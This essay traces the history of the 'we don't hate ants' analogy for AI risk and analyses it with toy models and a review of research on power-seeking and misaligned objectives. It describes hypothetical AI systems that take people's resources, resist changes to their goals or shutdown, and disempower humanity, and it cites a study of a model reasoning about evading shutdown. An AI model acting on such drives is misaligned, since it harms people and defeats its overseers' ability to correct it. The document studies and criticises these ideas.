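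An earlier use by either man could settle the matter. It might be found in Hawking's Google talk or in Tegmark's Reddit session of August 2014, which covered AI safety among other topics, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Max Tegmark* (2014). By June 2015, Tegmark was impatient with the story that the dam example corrects. In *CBS takes on AI*, Tegmark (2015) was pleased that a television report had avoided the "tired old 'robots-will-turn-evil' message", but he didn't mention ants. For now, the inventor of the example is unknown, but Hawking deserves credit for the famous wording and Tegmark for what is probably the earliest dated telling.

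### Older ants

Whoever thought of the dam, the comparison with ants was much older. In H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds* (1898), Martians overrun the south of England. In the chapter "The Man on Putney Hill", a soldier tells the narrator that fighting them is useless because it was never a war, "any more than there's war between man and ants". He says ants build their cities and have their revolutions only "until the men want them out of the way".

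Wells mentions no road or dam, but the men in the soldier's comparison are as indifferent to ants as Hawking's builder. The soldier then adds, "We're eatable ants", because the Martians seem to want people for food. Within a few lines, Wells moves from people being harmed as a by-product to people being harmed for use as a resource, or roughly from Hawking's warning to Yudkowsky's.

The soldier also plans to live in London's drains, steal nothing and leave whenever the Martians need the space, so that they will regard people as harmless vermin. This might work against an indifferent builder, but it is much less promising against the Martians, who want to eat people. The narrator loses faith in the plan when he sees that a week's digging has produced a tunnel barely ten yards long.

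The road in the image comes from the physicist Michio Kaku. In *Physics of the Impossible* (2008), he considers how we would look to a civilisation that could use the power of an entire galaxy. He rejects the plot of the film *Independence Day*, in which aliens strip one planet after another of its resources. He argues that a civilisation that powerful could mine countless dead planets without having to deal with inhabitants, so it would probably ignore us as we ignore an anthill. The main danger to ants, he writes, is that "we will pave them over because they are in the way".

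Kaku's version is about aliens but is otherwise nearly the same as Musk's road version. Kaku uses it as Hawking used the dam, to correct a film about hostile invaders. He also gives a reason to expect harm as a by-product rather than from competition for resources, but that reason applies better to visitors from another star than to an AI built on Earth, whose nearest source of minerals would be Earth itself.

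Kaku also tells a gentler version, in which the nest survives. *The Fermi Paradox* (2014), a Wait But Why essay about why we have not heard from aliens, quotes him describing an anthill in a forest with a ten-lane superhighway being built next to it. He asks whether the ants could understand what the highway is or what its builders intend. This version is only about the gap in intelligence, and it illustrates how aliens could be all around us without our noticing. The essay adds that the conquistador Pizarro would hardly have stopped to help or smash an anthill on his way through Peru. He is indifferent to the ants but does them no harm because they aren't in his way.

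Kaku later applied the road image to AI in a 2016 CNBC interview, the year after Hawking's answers. Dixon (2016), in *How Likely Is a "Terminator" Future?*, quotes him as saying that if you are building a highway and meet an anthill, "you just pave over the ants". Kaku was defending what he called the "Terminator" idea, which Hawking had used ants to correct.

Newspaper readers had already seen the comparison with AI by 2014. That year Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of AI more intelligent than people, and Musk tweeted about the subject while reading it. *Machines making people look like ants*, a column by the Canadian journalist Olson, discussed both the book and the tweet. The column is undated, but it refers to the warning that Hawking and his three colleagues published that spring.

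Olson took from Bostrom the idea that people may one day be to AI what insects are to people. He wrote that governments might then be no better placed to negotiate than "a kid's ant farm on the way to the dump". Those remarks are mostly about the gap in power and intelligence, but Olson opened the column with a building project of his own. While levelling the path outside his house, he lifted a paving stone and found an ant colony underneath, with workers carrying larvae along its exposed roads. He said "Sorry guys" and emptied a bag of sand over the ground.

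This contains nearly every element of the dam example, on a smaller scale and about a year earlier, and Olson was already using it to explain AI. But he wasn't indifferent to the ants. He wrote that he "felt benign toward the ants" and buried their city anyway, because he cared less about their welfare than about a level path. If a well-disposed builder behaves like that, an AI that cared about us only a little might not be much safer than one that didn't care at all.

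## How the image was retold from 2015 to 2026

The dam was the first part of the image to be dropped. In October 2015 The Independent kept only the ants in its headline on Stephen Hawking, which said that AI could wipe out humanity "when it gets too clever as humans will be like ants". Without the dam, the comparison doesn't explain why anyone would die, because being less clever than people does ants no harm until somebody wants the ground they live in. In the headline, the danger comes from cleverness alone, whereas Hawking had blamed cleverness combined with goals that differ from ours.

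The article quoted Hawking's passage in full, so anyone who read past the headline could find the sentence about goals. But the reporter summed up the danger as computers so competent that they "kill us by accident". The engineer in Hawking's image floods the anthill as planned, having already decided that its loss doesn't matter. More care or skill can prevent accidents, but neither would protect the ants from this engineer.

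Some people who had worried about AI for years were delighted with the coverage. One of them, a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, wrote on an internet forum that properly discussed AI risk was "now officially mainstream", and was pleased that a gadget website had even mentioned Omohundro. Forum members then discussed what a Reddit answer leaves out. One wished for a much shorter version of an essay by Yudkowsky that tells a story about goals, which takes longer to tell than one about ants. In the story, a genie asked to get an old woman out of a burning building blows the building up, doing exactly what the words of the wish require and ignoring everything else the person wanted.

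### The institute's website and the lecture stage

Tegmark's Future of Life Institute also explained the problem with an example about traffic. It appears in the institute's *AI FAQ* (2015), dated 12 October, the day Tegmark reposted Hawking's answers. In the example, your task is to reduce congestion in San Francisco, whatever the consequences. You might start by retiming the traffic lights, but you could reduce congestion more by closing every bridge from 5 to 10 in the morning to keep cars out of the city. That would also prevent people from getting around, when the purpose of reducing congestion was to make getting around easier.

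In this example, someone chose the goal, and the harm comes from what they forgot to include. The bridges are a closer comparison than the dam for readers who might one day help choose an AI's goals. Later speakers repeated the ant example, perhaps because nobody dies in the traffic example.

The dam appears twice in the Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an introduction for the general public with versions in six other languages. The first telling repeats Hawking's almost word for word without crediting him. It comes after examples of AI systems that do harm while carrying out useful tasks. In one, a superintelligent system takes on an ambitious geoengineering project to alter the climate, wrecks the ecosystem as a side effect, and treats people's attempts to stop it as a threat.

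The AI's geoengineering project is much like Hawking's dam, since it is huge, green and well meant, but the people in this scenario resist. Hawking's ants never do, so his builder doesn't have to decide how to respond, and the dam example cannot show how an indifferent agent might come to harm people on purpose.

In the page's second telling, the builder's advantage is intelligence. People usually bear ants no grudge but are cleverer than ants, and when an anthill stands where a dam should go, that is "too bad for the ants". When Tegmark told the story in Scientific American, the advantage was power. The two are different, because a brilliant person with no money or machinery is little danger to an anthill. Elsewhere the page links them by arguing that people control tigers by being smarter, not stronger. Both of the page's tellings come just after a sentence about aligning an AI's goals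 with ours, so readers have the explanation before they reach the ants.

The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris also kept the explanation in a 2016 TED talk. According to the transcript at Digitalcast, Harris dismissed the fear of malicious robot armies and said that the concern was machines so competent that "the slightest divergence between their goals and our own could destroy us". He said that we don't hate ants and sometimes take pains to step over them on the pavement, but that when their presence seriously conflicts with one of our goals, such as constructing "a building like this one", we annihilate them without a qualm.

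Harris, unlike Hawking, acknowledges that the same people can be considerate to ants on the pavement and ruthless to them on a building site. But his example doesn't support the claim that the "slightest" divergence in goals can be fatal. Our goals differ from ants' goals about as much as goals can, and most colonies survive us because we rarely want the same ground. The example shows that a divergence can be fatal when it leads to a conflict over something both parties need. The Future of Life Institute's report on the talk (2016) ended with Harris's warning that we may be building "some sort of god" and should make sure that we can live with it.

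In August 2016 the venture capitalist Brad Feld gave two talks in Minneapolis, one of them to employees of the retailer Target. In one of the talks (he couldn't remember which), he compared people's future relations with a superintelligence to ants' relations with people. He was "very optimistic about the superintelligence". He had first seen the analogy in "The AI Revolution", a Wait But Why essay, and not in Hawking's answers.

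In Feld's version, people study ants, keep them in ant farms, accidentally ride bicycles over their hills, call the exterminator when a line of them crosses the kitchen, and live peacefully beside them on 40 acres. To the ants, people are giant forces that they can't picture or communicate with, and that occasionally change their world for better or worse. This describes how people treat ants more accurately than the dam example does.

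Feld's comparison doesn't justify his optimism or anyone else's pessimism. The ants on the 40 acres and the ants in the kitchen are equally far below us in intelligence. Their fates differ because of what the person wants at the time, and the comparison leaves out what a superintelligence would want. Feld seemed unsure of the comparison and ended by inviting readers to help him improve it.

### *Life 3.0* and *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*

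By 2017 the dam example had something like a standard wording. In *Life 3.0*, published that year, Tegmark told readers that they were probably not "an ant hater who steps on ants out of malice", then put them in charge of "a hydroelectric green energy project" with an anthill "in the region to be flooded". This is Hawking's sentence without the word "evil". In 2015 Tegmark had told the story in his own words. The change doesn't settle who invented the example, since people sometimes adopt a famous friend's wording of their own idea.

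*Life 3.0* also changed the ending. Hawking had written "Let's not place humanity in the position of those ants", an appeal to everybody. In the book, "the beneficial-AI movement" wants to avoid this, so the image now helps explain a particular group's goals.

When the book was new, Tegmark retold the image in the first person to The Guardian, saying that he doesn't hate ants, but if you put him in charge of building a hydroelectric plant "in an anthill area, too bad for the ants". He said the real worry with advanced AI was competence, not malevolence. The Otago Daily Times reprint, *Smarter than us*, has "incompetence" instead of "competence".

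Changing "competence" to "incompetence" reverses Tegmark's argument. The obvious remedy for an incompetent AI is to build a better one, which in Tegmark's view would make matters worse if its goals were wrong. An attentive reader could catch the error, because Tegmark says in the next sentence that a superintelligent AI is by definition very good at attaining its goals. But the error is easy to miss, because most people already expect incompetence from a computer that causes trouble.

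Hawking's last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, came out in October 2018, seven months after his death. It repeats the Reddit passage, changing little more than a comma and a hyphen, as the extract published by the World Economic Forum shows. On Reddit he had been answering a teacher who was tired of the Terminator. In the book, he also warns that AI might develop a will of its own that conflicts with ours, and asks what would happen if autonomous weapons had something like the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden stock market plunge. A machine with a conflicting will sounds more like an opponent than like the dam builder, who means the ants no harm.

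### Musk's house cats and anthills

In his earlier comparisons, Musk likened people to pets. The Journal's *Tech billionaire believes robots will reduce us* reported that he told the Code Conference in California in June 2016 that any rate of progress in AI would leave us so far behind that we would be "a pet basically. Like a house cat". In an interview with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, covered in TweakTown's *Elon Musk on AI*, he compared people to Labradors.

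Musk called the house cat the benign scenario. People feed their cats and take them to the vet, so the comparison assumes an AI that is fond of us, or at least willing to look after us. But the South China Morning Post (2016) quotes him as saying "I don't love the idea of being a house cat", and describes his proposed solution, a wireless link between brain and computer called neural lace, which would give people their own digital layer of intelligence. This is a reasonable answer if the trouble is the gap in intelligence, but it wouldn't change the machines' goals.

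By April 2018, Musk was using the anthill image. In Chris Paine's documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*, he says that an AI with a goal would destroy humanity "as a matter of course" if people were in its way, without giving it a thought. Live Science quotes the rest of his remark: "We don't hate ants, we're just building a road. So, goodbye, anthill."

The road version is brief but has nearly everything the image needs. The AI has a goal, people are in its path, and no hatred is involved. Musk also makes the harm conditional on humanity being in the way. He doesn't explain why an AI's goal would require the place we live, and a road, unlike a reservoir, can bend around an anthill, so his builder looks a little more careless than Hawking's.

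On 6 April, Musk told his Twitter followers that they could watch the film free until Sunday night. Ducharme (2018) reported in *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again* that in the same thread he posted "You are my creator, but I am your master", a line he credited to Mary Shelley. Frankenstein's creature says this to the man who made and abandoned him, whom he has come to hate, whereas Musk says in the film that AI needs no hard feelings to destroy us.

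Headline writers chose Musk's warnings that a company with a "godlike" superintelligence could take over the world and that an AI could become an immortal dictator over his anthill image. Fox Business' *Elon Musk* began with the god-like AI and mentioned the anthill only in its last quotation. The dictator and the anthill illustrate different dangers, since a dictator needs subjects and cares a great deal about what they do, while a road builder has no use for the ants and doesn't care whether they exist.

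In September 2020 the journalist Kara Swisher recalled two of Musk's earlier metaphors and asked him for one that described the current state of AI. She said he had once claimed that AI would treat us like house cats and would be too smart to hate us, and had later, in his office, switched to anthills. As she remembered his argument, only somebody who was "kind of a jerk" would kick over an anthill, but people making a highway would roll straight over one.

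In Picciano's transcript of the exchange, in *Elon Musk Podcast*, Musk replied that he had just been pointing out that AI does not need to hate us to destroy us, and that "It's a risk not a prediction." The AI's "goal" from the film had become "a particular direction", which makes the machine sound more like a vehicle than a planner. Swisher called the anthill a switch from the house cat, but the two images don't contradict each other, because Musk had offered the cat as the good outcome and the anthill is a bad one.

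Musk said in the interview that he was describing a risk, not making a prediction, but retellings did not preserve that qualification well. The title of the episode, The New York Times' *Elon Musk* (2020), continues with the words "A.I. Doesn't Need to Hate Us to Destroy Us", which don't distinguish a risk from a prediction. Picciano, who blogs at the City University of New York, thought the most telling part was Musk's claim that computers have far greater potential for intelligence than biology does. He drew a prediction from the interview, concluding that with speculation about the future "it is rarely the whether but the when!"

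### The atoms sentence in titles

The British science journalist Tom Chivers used part of Yudkowsky's sentence as the title of his 2019 book about Yudkowsky and the community around him, *The AI Does Not Hate You*. The title is ominous to readers who know the rest of the sentence, but others could take it as reassurance because it leaves out the threat, which comes in the part about atoms. The paperback is titled *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*.

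Yudkowsky used the whole sentence himself in Time magazine in March 2023, in an article calling for a worldwide halt to the training of large AI systems. He changed the order to put love before hate. He also explained that this is what we get if nobody manages to make an AI care about us, a condition missing from the sentence on its own, and that nobody yet knew how to do it. Even after the sentence became famous, he still included his argument about goals, at least when he had the space of a magazine article.

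In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence. The title states a condition and a conclusion, but doesn't mention atoms or feelings to explain how one leads to the other. It also doesn't allow for Musk's distinction, since readers will almost certainly take "everyone dies" as a prediction.

While promoting the book, Yudkowsky used an ant comparison on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast. *How Afraid of the A.I. Apocalypse Should We Be?* (Ezra's Bookshelf, 2025) dates the episode to 15 October. Yudkowsky said that people who build a skyscraper on the site of an anthill don't mean to kill the ants: "we're trying to build a skyscraper". The computer scientist Cal Newport quoted the line to criticise the interview in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*

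The skyscraper, like the dam, is a milder image than the atoms sentence that made Yudkowsky famous, because it takes up only one plot of land. A listener who remembered only the skyscraper might reasonably ask why humanity couldn't live beside it. In Newport's summary, we would be so "unimportant and puny" that the machines wouldn't consider us at all, whereas in the atoms sentence the AI may well consider us as a supply of material.

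Hawking and Musk say that the builder does not hate the ants. Yudkowsky also changed this part, saying instead that the builder is not *trying* to kill them. This is a stronger claim, because people can kill on purpose without hatred. It fits cases where the harm is a by-product, but not the atoms sentence, because an AI that takes people apart for their atoms does so on purpose.

### The debate of 2026

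The comparison eventually became familiar enough to have a name. *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a column in *The American Conservative*, calls it "the so-called ant hill analogy". The columnist, a sceptic who had lived through predictions of nuclear winter and climate disaster, asked an AI how AI could plausibly cause human extinction and found some of its ideas "scarily plausible". The column explains that machines wouldn't hate us and we would just be in the way, like an ant hill on the site of a skyscraper. It asks whether the construction crew would hesitate "to kick it over and continue the real job".

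Swisher said that only a jerk would kick over an anthill. The crew don't need to kick it, because the foundations will destroy the nest anyway, and the kick adds a touch of spite that the image was supposed to remove. The writer does keep the point about goals, blaming "badly specified" objectives. But in the next example, an AI told to stop humans from making war decides to end humanity. That AI kills people to achieve its goal, not because they are in the way of another project or because it can use their atoms.

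Gregory Stock, a biophysicist, made the comparison in a 2026 book on AI and the human future. In an extract published in Live Science, *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, he supposes that within 200 years we might seem like ants to superintelligences and "be disposed of easily, even inadvertently". To support this, he asks how much we worry about a hornet nest we destroy. But people usually destroy hornet nests on purpose, because hornets sting, so a superintelligence that saw us as hornets would have noticed us and decided that we were a threat. Stock himself does not believe in the doomsday scenarios.

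Public alarm rose that September, when Jacob Coxon, an engineer, resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believed it could kill us all by the end of the decade. The journalist Jonathan Cook discussed the warning in *Super-intelligent AI won’t kill us*, writing that a superintelligence would probably have no more regard for us than we have for "less intelligent species, such as ants or spiders". Cook leaves out the builder and the project, and says of the AI's goals only that "we cannot begin to fathom" them. Hawking's claim was that the goals might not match ours. People can try to correct mismatched goals, but they couldn't check whether the correction had worked if nobody could understand the AI's goals.

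Legislators were by then considering outright bans. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, written for the British radio station LBC, Miotti reported that the MP Alex Sobel had introduced a bill on 8 September to prohibit superintelligence, with support from several parties, and that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar had announced legislation in the United States. The American vice president, J. D. Vance, had told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". Eleven years after Hawking tried to replace the Terminator with a civil engineer, Vance was using an older image, from a novel published in 1818.

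Miotti, whose non-profit ControlAI campaigns for a ban, describes the danger as swarms of AI systems that could outcompete humanity and overpower governments. The dam example involves no such contest. Hawking's point about goals is also less useful to Miotti, because Hawking wanted researchers to work out how to make AI beneficial, while Miotti wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, whatever goals its makers intend for it.

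### What the shorter versions leave out

| Version | Builder | Project | What happens to the ants | Are goals mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking, 2015 and 2018 | "you" | green hydroelectric project | the reservoir floods the nest | yes, just before the ants |
| The Independent, headline, 2015 | none | none | humans "will be like ants" | no |
| Future of Life Institute, second telling | "we" | hydroelectric dam | "too bad for the ants" | yes, just before the ants |
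| Harris, 2016 | "we" | "a building like this one" | we annihilate them | yes, as a conflict of goals |
| Feld, 2016 | none | none | people study, ignore or kill them | no |
| Musk in the film, 2018 | "we" | road | "goodbye, anthill" | yes, "if AI has a goal" |
| Musk to Swisher, 2020 | "we" | road | we "roll over" the nest | only as "a particular direction" |
| Yudkowsky to Klein, 2025 | "we" | skyscraper | it replaces the ant heap | only as what "we're trying" to do |
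| The American Conservative, undated | construction crew | skyscraper | the crew kick the nest over | yes, "badly specified" objectives |
| Stock, 2026 | none | none | "disposed of easily" | no |
| Cook, 2026 | none | none | people have little regard for them | only as beyond our understanding |

These few versions can't show how common each kind is, but the ones that leave out the project tend to leave out the goals too. This makes sense because the project is how a listener knows that the builder wants something. Without the dam, road or skyscraper, the image shows only that one being is much cleverer than the other.

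Whether a retelling mentions the builder's goals seems to depend more on its length than its date. A headline in October 2015 already omitted them, while Musk still included them in 2018. Speakers who have a few sentences usually say what the builder wants, but headline writers and authors who mention ants only in passing usually don't.

Someone who hears only that a superintelligence would see us as ants, with no mention of its goals, can make the obvious objection that people leave most ants alone. Hawking could have replied that the ants are in danger when the builder needs their valley for a reservoir. Neither Cook's version nor Feld's includes the valley, which is why a pessimist and an optimist could use the same comparison equally well.

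The listener also gets different advice depending on the explanation. If the danger comes from mismatched goals, the remedy is to learn how to give an AI goals that include us, as Hawking urged. If it comes from the gap in intelligence, that research seems irrelevant, and it makes more sense to narrow the gap with brain implants or to ban building AI far more intelligent than people.

Even the fuller versions rarely explain where the builder's goal came from. Hawking puts the reader in charge of a dam, and Musk describes a road that "we" are already building. People choose the goal in the examples of the San Francisco traffic, the geoengineering project and the AI told to stop war, but none of those examples includes ants.

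## The argument in formal terms

The dam example is about by-product harm and the atoms sentence is about resource harm, although they sound like the same warning. Simple arithmetic shows how much the stronger party would give up in each case by sparing the weaker one.

### The cost of saving the nest

Suppose a builder chooses the water level h behind a dam, and the project is worth 10h − 0.5h². Higher water produces more electricity, but each extra metre needs a bigger wall, so it adds less than the metre before. The value peaks at 50, when h is 10. An anthill stands at a height of 9 and floods once the water reaches it.

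The formula leaves out the ants, so the builder picks 10 and floods the nest. Stopping just short of 9 would have saved the nest and yielded about 49.5, which is about 0.5, or 1% of the project's value, less. A builder who gives the nest any weight above 0.5 will therefore keep the water below it.

The formula equals 50 − 0.5(10 − h)², which makes it easy to calculate the loss from saving a nest at other heights.

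| Height of the nest | What an indifferent builder does | Cost of keeping it dry |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | floods it | 12.5 |
| 9 | floods it | 0.5 |
| 9.9 | floods it | 0.005 |
| 11 | leaves it dry | 0 |

Saving the nests near the planned waterline would sacrifice almost no value, because the value hardly changes close to its peak. An indifferent builder, who gives the ants zero weight, still floods them for a gain of 0.005.

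A builder who hated ants would endanger more nests than one who was indifferent to them. The nest at 11 is safe from this indifferent builder, but might not be safe from a malicious one. Raising the water to 11 would reduce the project's value from 50 to 49.5, so a builder who valued drowning a nest at more than 0.5 would do it.

### When the victim is the material

Now suppose that an AI makes paperclips and gains 1 from every unit of matter it uses. It can reach 50 units, 5 of which are people and everything they live on. The AI scores 50 if it uses everything and 45 if it spares people, so people survive only if it gives them a weight above 5.

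That is ten times the loss from saving the nest, but the numbers are invented. If people made up only half a unit, sparing them would mean a loss of 0.5, the same as for the nest at 9. The more important difference is in what could reduce the loss.

The builder gains nothing from dead ants. If somebody offers to move the nest for 0.1, the builder can still fill the reservoir to 10 and end up with 49.9, so it will save the ants if it gives them any weight above 0.1. Moving people would not help them, because the AI would want their atoms wherever they went.

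Better technology could also help the ants but hurt the people. A cleverer engineer might find a cheaper way to keep the nest dry. But if the AI learns to get twice as much out of each unit of matter, it would give up 10 instead of 5 by sparing people. If it gave people a weight of 7, it would have spared them before the improvement but would kill them after it.

A larger supply of matter elsewhere doesn't reduce the AI's loss, since an AI that can reach five million units still gives up 5 by leaving people alone. It would lose nothing by sparing them only if it had enough without them, or if collecting their atoms used more resources than the atoms provided.

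Yudkowsky made this calculation in words in 2016, when he called leaving you alive an opportunity cost. The term also applies to the dam, because a builder who saves the nest gives up 0.5. In both arguments, an agent that gives the victim no weight won't accept any opportunity cost, however small.

### Features that the goal leaves out

Stuart Russell has described the problem more generally. If a system optimises a function of many variables, but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which this is certain to happen.

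In the model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. The person gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of these features. All the features are subject to one shared limit, so once the world reaches it, raising one feature means lowering another. Each feature also has a minimum value. The robot keeps changing the world to raise its score on the goal it was given, until that score is as close as possible to the highest achievable.

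Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every feature missing from the goal ends up at its minimum. If a missing feature were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little without doing worse by its own standard, and use the room this frees to raise a feature that the goal includes. The world would therefore not yet be in its final state.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the best possible total is 20, with each at 5. A system that maximises only revenue plus engagement will raise those two to about 7.1 each and push diversity and well-being to zero, for a total of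 about 14.1.

A total of 14.1 is worse than 20, but it isn't a catastrophe. The second theorem gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level of welfare, the achievable states of the world that are at least that good must form a compact set, which here means roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. If this condition holds, any incomplete goal will eventually bring welfare down to any chosen level or below it, whatever method the robot uses, provided that the floor of some missing feature is low enough. The condition isn't unusual, since steadily diminishing returns on every feature satisfy it, along with some technical assumptions.

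The theorem fits the atoms sentence much better than the dam. Leaving something out of a goal is dangerous when the agent can gain by sacrificing it. In the theorem the robot always can, because the features share one limit, so taking from a missing feature gives it something to use, as the paperclip maker can use people's matter. With the dam, the builder's goal leaves out the nest at 11 as completely as the nest at 9, but flooding the higher nest would free nothing the builder wants, so it stays dry.

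The result also fails if the robot leaves every missing feature unchanged, because any gain by the robot's standard is then a real gain for the person. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this is hard to arrange, since somebody would have to protect a large and unknown set of features.

Another remedy is to let the person change the goal at regular intervals. This does not help in the worst case, because the robot could do enormous damage for a tiny gain before the person reacted, so the person would do best to switch it off at once. But each small step can be an improvement if the robot never wastes resources and the person always chooses the features that matter most at that moment. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for the person to keep up, and must not interfere with changes to its goal.

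Stopping early may even be enough. In the recommendation example, the total rises at first and falls only as the system keeps optimising. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) accordingly lists the paper among works that propose limiting an AI's optimisation power.

### Why an AI would want resources

In the paperclip example, the AI seeks matter to make paperclips. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that AIs with almost any other goal would seek it too. He called such tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

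Omohundro presented the argument in ten minutes at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, and later published a transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, however its makers built it. If its preferences are inconsistent, it will waste resources. A system that would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis could travel in circles forever without improving its situation. Omohundro expected that a system able to modify itself would remove such faults and come to act like the rational agent of economics, which weighs possible outcomes by their probability and chooses the action with the best expected result. For almost all goals, he said, more space, time, energy and matter make success easier, and such an agent has no built-in concern for whoever gets hurt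 when it acquires them.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gave the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. He explained that it would benefit from more computing power, and from money for chess books and tutors, so it would have a reason to break into computers and rob banks. If others had what it needed, it might get it by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". The list includes trade because the robot has no preference for crime, though a much stronger party might not bother to trade.

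Omohundro thought disaster could be avoided. He compared the robot to a human sociopath fixated on chess, and noted that laws usually keep sociopaths from causing harm. He wanted AIs to be given cooperative goals and to be restrained by a legal system. Legal restraint works only while the police are stronger than the robot, so it offers little protection in the situation the anthill image describes.

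He also expected the chess robot to resist anyone who tried to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. This would rule out updating a robot's goal as problems appear. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues instead that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, AIs may be easier to correct than Omohundro feared, but they would still have a use for other people's resources.

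Omohundro's argument gives part of the motive missing from the atoms sentence. But *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) states the conclusion as advice to the chess player, which "should try to get more resources" if they would improve its play, and this is good advice for someone who cares only about chess.

### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that people who fear AI have drawn too strong a conclusion from this argument. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Only the third would justify fear for humanity's survival, and Thorstad argues that nobody has established it.

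Thorstad, like Omohundro, uses the example of robbing a bank. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Omohundro could accept this, since his robot robs the bank only because it values nothing except chess. They disagree about whether a real AI will be more like the robot or Thorstad.

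Thorstad accepts that AIs will probably be misaligned to some degree. But an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned without being a cause for concern. To be catastrophic, an AI would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or have other goals that could grow large enough to outweigh it, as happens when the paperclip maker doubles its output.

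Thorstad thinks the known failures of trained systems are not nearly bad enough to suggest this. In one, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys started collecting keys and ignoring the chests. He argues that language models understand people's intentions too well to make such mistakes. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, an idea he took from Russell. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

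A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a powerful AI would do. Hibbard and Yudkowsky had already argued over the difference between knowing what people want and wanting it too, and GPT-4o's answer is mainly evidence that it knows what people want. Still, the burden of proof is on those who predict catastrophe, and examples about keys and chests don't meet it.

Some researchers have tried to prove that AIs will seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that, in a certain kind of model, most possible goals favour keeping options open, and switching the agent off closes nearly all of its options. They counted goals by shuffling the values that an agent assigns to the possible outcomes, and showed that at least as many shuffles favour staying on as favour shutting down.

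Thorstad replies that we can't infer from the count which goals an AI will have. In his example, he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling his values among these four outcomes would lead him to commit a crime, but he prefers to help partly because of his upbringing, not by luck. Training might shape an AI's preferences in the same way.

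Tarsney (2025) had partly defended the theory the year before. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* responds to an earlier paper by Thorstad criticising the same theorems, and to work by another sceptic, Dmitri Gallow. Tarsney measures power by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. He proves that if one option offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to take the larger option. If that option extends the agent's range in every direction, as extra money or energy roughly would, the agent is almost certain to take it and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

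Most real choices are less clear, because each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The other option lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one will choose the first option, which makes a good result certain, while the second gives only a 5/6 chance. An agent that likes only one outcome will choose the second option, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Ranking either option as giving more power would therefore fail to predict one of these choices, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power could always predict what agents choose.

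The problem mostly goes away when an agent can get nearly absolute power, as in the anthill image, because it could then bring about whatever it happens to want. Tarsney thinks the theory may predict relatively little in a world of many rivals, where grabbing power is risky.

He also points out that one agent can have power without reducing another's. If friends are ordering a pizza together and each would give way to anyone who asked for a different topping, they all have absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when they want different things and won't give way.

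Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AIs will be close to random, so his proofs don't answer Thorstad's point about the old lady. They make the anthill image more plausible for an AI that already has a good chance of overpowering everyone and has goals unrelated to ours, but they don't show that anyone will build such an AI. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne still defend the argument against critics, but they don't rely on it alone. They also expect AIs to form goals that conflict with ours, and consider the record of alignment techniques uninspiring.

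If rewarding an AI for success reliably taught it to seek power, the details of its training would matter less. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested whether it does, using OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small language model whose developers released copies from many stages of training. They gave each copy the same 76 tasks and had another model judge whether the answers showed reasoning such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. Before the model learned from preferences and rewards, 19 of its answers showed such reasoning. The number reached 35 early in the stage that rewarded correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, then fell to 9 by the end.

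This is evidence, though not strong, against a simple rule that more reward training means more power-seeking. The test covered what a small model wrote, not what it did, and a second judge agreed with only 55% of the verdicts at the peak. The model was also rewarded for solving self-contained problems, where seizing resources would have helped little.

### Caplan's answers

Yudkowsky listed four statements and asked which of them Bryan Caplan denied. Caplan answered each on his economics blog in 2016, showing that someone could accept the atoms sentence and remain unworried.

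| Yudkowsky's statement | Caplan's answer |
|---|---|
| An intelligent AI can have almost any goal, and AIs are not automatically nice | Agreed that they are not automatically nice, but found the rest too full of jargon to judge |
| A paperclip maker doesn't hate you, but leaving you alive costs it paperclips | "Agree" |
| AIs might gain abilities very rapidly, or become far more capable than others | Disagreed, "at least in spirit" |
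| Unfriendly AI is therefore a critical problem | Disagreed |

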